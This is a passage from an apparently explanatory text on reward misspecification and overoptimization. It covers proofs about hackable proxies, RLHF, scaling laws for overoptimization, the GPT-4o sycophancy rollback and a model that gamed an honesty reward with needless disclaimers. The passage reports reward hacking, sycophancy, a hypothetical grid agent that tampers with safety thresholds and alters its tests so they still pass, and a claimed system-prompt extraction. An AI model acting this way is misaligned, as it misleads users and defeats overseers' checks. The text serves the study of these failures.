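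It is debatable whether some of the falls in true reward were worse outcomes. In the pandemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy, but the true reward fell because, unlike the proxy, it included the political damage of acting before the public could see any danger.

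In the insulin task, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. A patient who could afford the larger network's treatment might well choose it.

Under four of the nine proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose, although some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran. Pan and colleagues also designed all nine proxies to be wrong, so we can't infer from five failures in nine how often a proxy would fail if its designer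 were trying to get it right. The experiments do show that a more capable agent can earn less true reward under the same proxy, and that the drop can come without much warning.

### Discoveries come from the same search

Stopping agents from doing anything unexpected, in order to prevent exploits, would also stop them from finding anything new. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

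Besides Move 37, the collection's examples of useful surprises include the poker program Libratus. It beat champion players in 2017 partly by making aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not then part of top-level play. Another program designed quantum-optics experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. The collection also includes an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game because they made it look successful.

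The search procedure can't distinguish a discovery from an exploit. Libratus and the boat both found unfamiliar behaviour with a high score, but only the poker score matched the real goal. People need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as whether a proposed experiment works when they build it. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show whether discoveries or exploits are more common.

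### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal answer, and it is a strict one. Hackability, which the cleaning robot's rooms illustrated earlier, applies to any two reward functions that rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, no improvement on the proxy can make the true result worse.

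The house with three rooms shows how easily a proxy fails this test. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner and the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

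Even the first proxy fails once the robot can randomise which rooms it cleans. Plan A is to clean the attic half the time, which gives a proxy score and a true value of 0.5 each. Plan B is to clean the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time. The proxy ranks A higher because B scores only 0.4, but B is much better, with a true value of 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and so is useless as a guide. The probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so there is always a proxy gain small enough for a loss elsewhere to outweigh it. Restricting the robot to policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. Useful unhackable proxies exist if the robot has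 a finite list of policies to choose from, as the first example shows.

The theorem guarantees only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. For example, a robot that fully maximises the first proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 out of 3 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest that later work should look for proxies that are approximately safe, safe with high probability, or safe under limited optimisation.

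### Leaving out something people value

Predicting how bad the result will be requires more assumptions about the world. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. The proxy includes some of them and leaves out at least one.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path from an illustrative starting point, with no attribute allowed below zero.

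| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site gains at first, because too little effort had gone into revenue. After that, every improvement in the proxy takes resources from diversity and well-being, until neither is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible level.

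In the table, that level is zero, which limits the damage. Their main theorem gives three conditions under which the damage has no limit: reducing one attribute must always make room for more of another, gains in some attributes must never make up for unlimited losses in the rest, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

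Suppose each unit of revenue is worth 3 to the designers. The first unit lowers well-being by 1 unit, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on. After two units of revenue the designers are ahead by 6 − 3 = 3. After five they are back where they started, at 15 − 15 = 0. After ten they have lost 25, and after a hundred they have lost 4,750. The agent keeps going because its score rises by the same amount each time.

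The model fits cases where a designer forgets or can't measure something that the agent can trade away without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that designers can get better results by revising the proxy as the situation changes, so the loss is unlimited only if nobody intervenes.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a further criticism by Neth (2026), who found the result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of proxy. A simplified objective might take some account of everything people value but get the proportions wrong.

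Cross and colleagues analysed proxies of this kind. Suppose the true value to people is 2a + b, but the agent maximises a + 2b. If the possible combinations lie on the line a + b = 10, the best choice for people is a = 10, worth 20, but the agent chooses b = 10, worth only 10. If they lie on the curve a² + b² = 100 instead, the best choice is worth 22.4 and the agent's is worth 17.9, a loss of about a fifth.

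Including every attribute in the proxy guarantees that the agent ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can be improved without giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind leads to any given point on the frontier, however little people value that point. In their restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all, though this would take extreme weights. Neth's point therefore holds as a limit on the first theorem, because when every attribute is included, the loss is no longer inevitable and depends on the weights and the shape of the trade-off.

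### One wrong value at a railway junction

The simplest example from Cross and colleagues has four possible outcomes. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls a switch for each. People want both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The agent has learned the right value for three outcomes and the wrong value for one.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value learned by the agent |
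|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that picks the outcome it values most causes the crash. A standard formula for weaker optimisation starts with all four outcomes equally likely, then makes each one's probability proportional to e raised to the power k × (the value the agent assigns it), where k measures how hard the agent optimises.

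| k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Here even a little optimisation does harm, because one wrong value out of four is a large error. In bigger systems the same mistake is much harder to notice. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so an agent with one wrong value still matches people's values on about 99.9999% of them. If the wrong value is the highest and belongs to the worst setting, the agent still chooses that setting.

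Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, any test that allows even one wrong value can pass an agent that is certain to end up at the worst outcome. The test can be less strict if people consider some outcomes perfect, because such an agent must then misjudge all of those as well as the worst one. If 20 of 100 outcomes are perfect, the agent needs at least 21 wrong values.

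The result also extends to worlds that vary continuously. In this setting, a tester checks randomly chosen situations and passes the agent if its values are usually close to people's. However strict the test, some agent can pass it while placing a high value on the worst possible situation and those almost identical to it, because the tester is unlikely to sample any of them.

All these results concern whether a disastrous proxy exists. Cross and colleagues say that they have not shown such proxies to be likely, and that the spike is not a natural kind of error. If the one wrong value at the junction is a random number between 0 and 1, assigned to a randomly chosen outcome, the agent still sends both trains straight on in 75% of cases, turns one train unnecessarily in 22.5%, and causes the crash in 2.5%.

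Random errors are more worrying when there are many outcomes. If one in a thousand settings of the 20 switches gets a random value, about 1,049 settings are wrong. If no correct value is above 0.9, the chance that none of the wrong settings scores above 0.9 is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁸, so the agent almost certainly picks a wrong setting. It has no tendency to pick the worst one, but its choice is no better than an arbitrary setting, which could make the railway unsafe.

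This calculation treats mistakes as independent. But an agent that had learned a general rule, such as "trains must not meet", would tend to be right or wrong about many settings at once. Much of the dispute over whether small errors are dangerous is about whether the errors that remain after real training are mostly independent or mostly correlated.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

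Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe if it scores only the outcome and not how the agent brought it about. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) The designer must supply all the bits before the agent learns how the world works and picks the policy that maximises the objective.

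In their simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that a given outcome turns out to be attainable, and v the required probability of a safe result. The designer then needs at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits. The expression in square brackets is roughly the information needed to point to one safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe and v is 99%, it comes to about 20 bits.

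The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Specifying one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the list needs about a billion entries, and the total is about 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes.

That would fit on a memory stick, but it is only a lower bound. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, including every future request and test log, might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The conclusion that nobody could supply enough information depends on these rough guesses.

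The result depends even more on the assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so an agent that learns one train crash is bad learns nothing about a crash on the next track. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that this generalisation helps little, because a whole group may be about as hard to reach as any one outcome in it.

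That may be true of narrow groups, but is much less plausible for broad ones. If half of all groups are safe and each is attainable half the time, the bound falls from 2.5 gigabytes to less than 2 bits. Real values lie somewhere between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't determine where. People certainly generalise far more than the first version allows, since nobody learns about train crashes separately for each track.

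The model helps explain why a flawed objective is more dangerous when the agent is competent. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal could change much of the world. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is given the objective of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, changes that an incompetent agent could not have got accepted.

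Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It starts from a set of harmless policies chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. The agent then maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the starting policies)

where a larger λ means harder optimisation. The solution has the same form as the railway formula, with λ in place of k. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than the starting policies, as long as some of those policies really are better than others.

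The 1,000 policies behaved similarly. Choosing at random gave an average true value of 5, keeping the best of ten gave 9, and keeping the best of 5,000 gave almost zero. But the theorem guarantees only that a helpful setting exists. The gain may be tiny, and finding the right λ requires some way of measuring the true value, which designers usually lack. Experiments on learned reward models have found the same rise and fall, and some researchers want to build the limit into the system's design. Later sections cover both.

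### Are small errors catastrophic?

Whether optimising a flawed objective hard leads to catastrophe depends partly on what counts as one. Cross and colleagues reserve the word for the worst possible outcome, and measure lesser disasters against any chosen threshold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that only a malicious agent would aim for the worst outcome, while the usual worry is that an agent will cause harm while pursuing something else. They also point out that calling a proxy hackable doesn't establish whether the resulting behaviour is harmful, since it could even be good. Falling short of the best result is not in itself a catastrophe either, because a result can be far from perfect and still be a large improvement.

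They propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value, B, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, O, is the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B

In one of their examples, a small simulated grid, the baseline B is about 7.8 and O is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained, so η is 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but by a negligible amount.

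The paper uses the building game Minecraft to explain why O is so low. A world of randomly chosen blocks contains none of the city that a player spent months building. It doesn't contain the player's idea of the worst possible city either, so it is still much better than what a malicious agent would build.

The new definition also corrects earlier work by Marklund and colleagues. An early version of their first paper used the result of maximising an unrelated goal with great skill as its reference point. They now call that problematic because how bad the result would be depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. The new scale makes it clearer what a proof of catastrophe would have to show, but it doesn't provide one.

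In practice, the results have been much milder than in the theorems. Marklund and colleagues say that most recorded cases of reward hacking did no serious harm, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. For example, a designer who sees a car waiting for ever on a slip road can add journey time to the reward. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

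This record is some evidence against the view that every small error leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence about very capable systems, because most of the cases come from games and simulations, where the agent could do little damage and its designers could start again. An agent with access to real computer systems has more ways to do harm. The theorems also don't describe most of what developers do, because they assume that an agent optimises a fixed objective without limit and that nobody intervenes.

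Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The attack on KataGo gives this some support, because researchers found the program's weakness only when they trained an opponent to look for it. KataGo's weakness only made it lose games of Go, and researchers had time to study it. In the electricity grid example, the company can restore the safety thresholds in an afternoon, but only if someone notices the change before the blackout.

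## Can the objective be learned from people instead of written by hand?

A designer who can't write a good reward function may still recognise good behaviour. For more than 25 years, researchers have therefore tried to fit reward functions to evidence of what people want, such as what they do or which of two results they prefer. More recently, developers have also described the behaviour they want in ordinary language and used models to grade answers against the description.

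### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, usually an expert's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. The advantage over copying the expert directly is that a reward is usually simpler to describe than the behaviour it produces and can carry over to new situations, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. For example, a car that copies a driver slowing down outside one school learns only about that stretch of road, but a reward that penalises risk to children applies outside every school.

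Learning a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway to work instead of the coast road. Rewards of 1 for the motorway and 0 for the coast road would explain this, but so would 10 and 0, or 101 and 100. A reward of 0 for both also fits, since a driver who doesn't care might as well take the motorway. Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The driver might also be avoiding bends rather than saving time, but an observer could find out by watching her choose between a fast, winding road and a slow, straight one.

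These ambiguities are manageable if the driver is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is much worse if she might not be. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, so the person's policy is p(R). The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and memory lapses. An observer sees only the policy, and for any reward, some planner would produce that same policy.

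Take a beginner at chess who often leaves her queen undefended. At least four explanations fit her play:

- She wants to win but overlooks threats.
- She wants to lose, but plans so badly that many of her moves are sound. Her blunders are her successes.
- She wants nothing and moves out of habit.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and does so perfectly.

All four explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games can't show which is correct. The choice matters a great deal if a machine is to help her, because under the second explanation it should teach her to lose.

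When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The last two explanations require little more than a description of the moves. The first is probably longer, because it must include what the beginner wants and all the ways she goes wrong. The second is about as long as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and then reverses it again in the planner. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore favours the useless ones and doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but they acknowledge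 that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

In practice, researchers add an assumption about how people make mistakes. A common one is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so they sometimes choose worse options, but less often than better ones. Suppose someone plans every evening to go running, then stays in bed on nine mornings out of ten. According to this formula, staying in bed is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to them than running, though the runner would probably call it a weakness. Treating a click on an infuriating post as evidence that the reader wanted to see it also assumes that people mostly choose what they value.

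People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, and that designers will have to build some of them in. Their theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but it leaves room for learning them with the help of such assumptions. (Assistance games, a later development of the same idea, have the machine act while it is still unsure of the person's goal.)

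### Learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs somebody to demonstrate the task. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method around such choices. Three processes run at the same time:

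1. The agent practises, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more reward from a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements.
2. The software picks pairs of video clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

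The reward model gives each clip a score, r, which is the sum of its predicted rewards for the steps in the clip. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(first clip preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73% and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Chess rating systems use the difference between two players' ratings in much the same way to estimate who will win.

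The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice, as in next-word prediction. If the first clip scores 1 higher than the second and the person chooses the first, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses the second, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent raises the second clip's score relative to the first's. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

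The formula makes the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed. It assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, but make more mistakes when they like the options almost equally. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. This means the predicted probability of either choice can never exceed 95%.

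The formula also uses how often people agree as a measure of how strongly they feel. Suppose 90 out of 100 raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke, and the other 10 find the joke deeply insulting. The best-fitting scores put the answer with the joke ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2. The scores would be the same if those 10 had only found the joke dull.

### A backflip from an hour of feedback

With this method, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips from about an hour of human feedback. On other tasks, their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

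Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but their paper included a hand-coded one. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used it for comparison. This reward increased with the number of flips the robot completed in a given time. Someone comparing clips can also respond to things the formula leaves out, such as a clumsy landing, without having to define clumsiness.

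Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on standard robot tasks and Atari games, where they could check the results against the true reward. Agents learned most of these tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback. On some tasks, agents trained on human choices did better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that people may have provided a better-shaped reward, which would happen if they gave the agent credit for getting closer to the goal.

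The person's judgement limits what the agent can learn. In one experiment from the same line of work, a simulated robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The reward model could not correct this, because its training data recorded which clip the person chose, not whether the hand was holding the ball. As with the chess beginner, a person's mistakes look the same in the data as their preferences.

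### Keeping close to the starting model

Developers of language models use the same procedure with written answers in place of clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains a reward model on their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

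E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the new model being trained, and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give each answer than the starting model was. If the two models are identical, it is zero. If the new model gives only half of the original answers, each twice as likely as before, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

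The number β sets the strength of the penalty. As in the railway junction example, the policy that maximises the whole expression multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimises for reward.

Suppose one in every 100 answers from the starting model flatters the user in a way that the reward model overrates, so that these answers score 1.0 and sound answers score 0.8.

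| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% |

A strong penalty keeps the flattery rare, but it holds back real improvements just as much. If the same 1% of answers had been better than the rest and deserved their higher score, the table would be identical. This is because the penalty limits how far training can follow the reward model but uses no information about where the reward model is wrong.

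### When a higher score stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far OpenAI's models could be optimised against a reward model before the results got worse. Doing this directly would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so they replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold standard.

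One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score follows the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are numbers that depend on the reward model. (This β is separate from the strength of the penalty.) The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the curve gives these values:

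| Answers per prompt, n | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising, as it did in the example with 1,000 policies. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it predicted results well with up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the curve is R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had almost the same α but a smaller β, so their curves peaked at a larger d. For example, if α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of about 7 to about 20.

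Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the length at which people stop reading. The researchers had seen very long answers become a problem in other experiments. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance. High scores then come partly from better answers and partly from lucky noise, so half of any apparent gain is real. The true score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall.

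Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion but did not overoptimise any more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold score if α and β stayed the same between rounds. In their tests, the widely used KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence, but they warn that this result may depend heavily on other training settings.

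The experiment leaves out human errors of judgment. Its gold standard defined what was right, so it could not be wrong in the way that the person fooled by the robot hand was. In real training, the reward model imperfectly predicts the raters' judgments, and the raters imperfectly judge what is good.

These were GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later researchers have found a similar pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the rise and fall also appears in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also cite a 2023 paper on using several reward models together. According to its title, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

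Aouad and colleagues tested how much further training can go with more comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. The peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

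A curve based on ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues also argue from a mathematical model that the best KL divergence to aim for grows with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by about 2.3. In that model, however, the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so the true score levels off when training goes too far but never falls. Real reward models also make errors that better use of the same data would have avoided, and these errors can make the true score fall. The experiments used no human raters, and instead of reinforcement learning they used methods that chose or reweighted answers the starting model had already written.

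### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

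For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores 1.15 and the flattering one 0.8. If the weight is above 1.2, the flattering answer scores higher, even though both signals still give each answer the same scores as before.

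OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it was flattering them. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

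The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block one.

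In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, which may be long before they learn whether the advice was good. In this way it resembles the engagement measures on Twitter.

This is OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment. It gives no weights for the signals and reports no experiment in which OpenAI removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could have encouraged flattery. Changing the prompt quickly reduced the problem, but that doesn't show that the earlier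 prompt caused it.

Evidence beyond this episode also links RLHF to sycophancy. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, describes a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. They also found that the people who supply comparisons tend to favour answers that match a user's views over accurate ones. Even a reward model that predicts these choices perfectly will therefore reward agreement with the user.

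Sycophancy has become less blatant but has not disappeared. Phan and colleagues asked nine current models to estimate the probability of uncertain events, with and without a hint of what the user believed or stood to gain. They measured how far the estimate moved towards the user's side, as a share of the distance it could have moved. If an estimate rises from 40% to 46% for a user who expects the event to happen, it has moved 6 of a possible 60 points, for a score of 10%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 35%.

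Parris suggests that part of the problem is that training reduces every complaint to the same number. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was false, slow, badly formatted or unwelcome, and training treats all four alike. It may therefore penalise a model for admitting uncertainty just as it does for interrupting. Parris would keep separate rewards for different kinds of complaint and prevent training from sacrificing honest admissions of uncertainty for other rewards. Parris reports no experiments, and gradient descent would still need a rule for combining the rewards when they conflict.

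### Disclaimers in place of honesty

Rewarding honesty directly can also cause problems. In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, and one reward was meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model kept gaming this reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from other training tasks that did mention one.

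Disclaimers could raise such a score. Suppose a grader gives a point for each limitation that an answer admits. An answer with one serious weakness earns 1 point for mentioning it and 6 if it adds five warnings that apply to almost anything, though the extra warnings make the important one harder for a reader to find. Parris, who wants to protect expressions of uncertainty, also warns that training could lead to excessive, counterproductive hedging.

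Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again. The mistake did much less harm than OpenAI's because the company noticed it before release. Staff could recognise gratuitous disclaimers, but a model that had learned to sound honest in a less conspicuous way would have been harder to catch.

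### Goals stated in words

OpenAI and Anthropic also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one of about 23,000 words. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. The documents contain principles, prohibitions and guidance for when instructions conflict. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also have to provide a document of this kind.

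A language model can read such a document, but reading it doesn't change the model's parameters, so developers have to turn the text into training data or rewards. Anthropic introduced one way to do this, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle from the constitution and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become examples for further training. In a second stage, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning, just as human choices do in RLHF. The written principles replace many human ratings, but the final training step still maximises a numerical reward.

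OpenAI holds that its reward signals should cover, among other things, how well a model follows the Model Spec. Before a release, experienced staff who know the document well also test whether the model behaves as it describes. The company says it teaches models to apply the principles partly through user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings therefore help determine what the principles mean in practice, and in April 2025 they made the model follow one of them less closely.

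Written instructions have advantages over both formulas and comparisons. An instruction not to be sycophantic covers flattery, false reassurance and encouraging someone's anger, including forms its writer never thought of. A reward model would have to infer the same rule from many separate choices, and could easily learn to reward a friendly tone instead. Instructions can also include reasons and exceptions. For example, a writer can ask a model to admit uncertainty when it affects a decision and to leave out warnings that don't. The writer doesn't have to define flattery or tact from scratch, because the model's training text supplies some of the background that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing from reward functions.

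Outsiders can also hold a company to a written standard. The Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, could therefore tell Fortune that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". With only reward weights to go by, he would have had trouble showing that the flattery was a failure rather than a deliberate choice.

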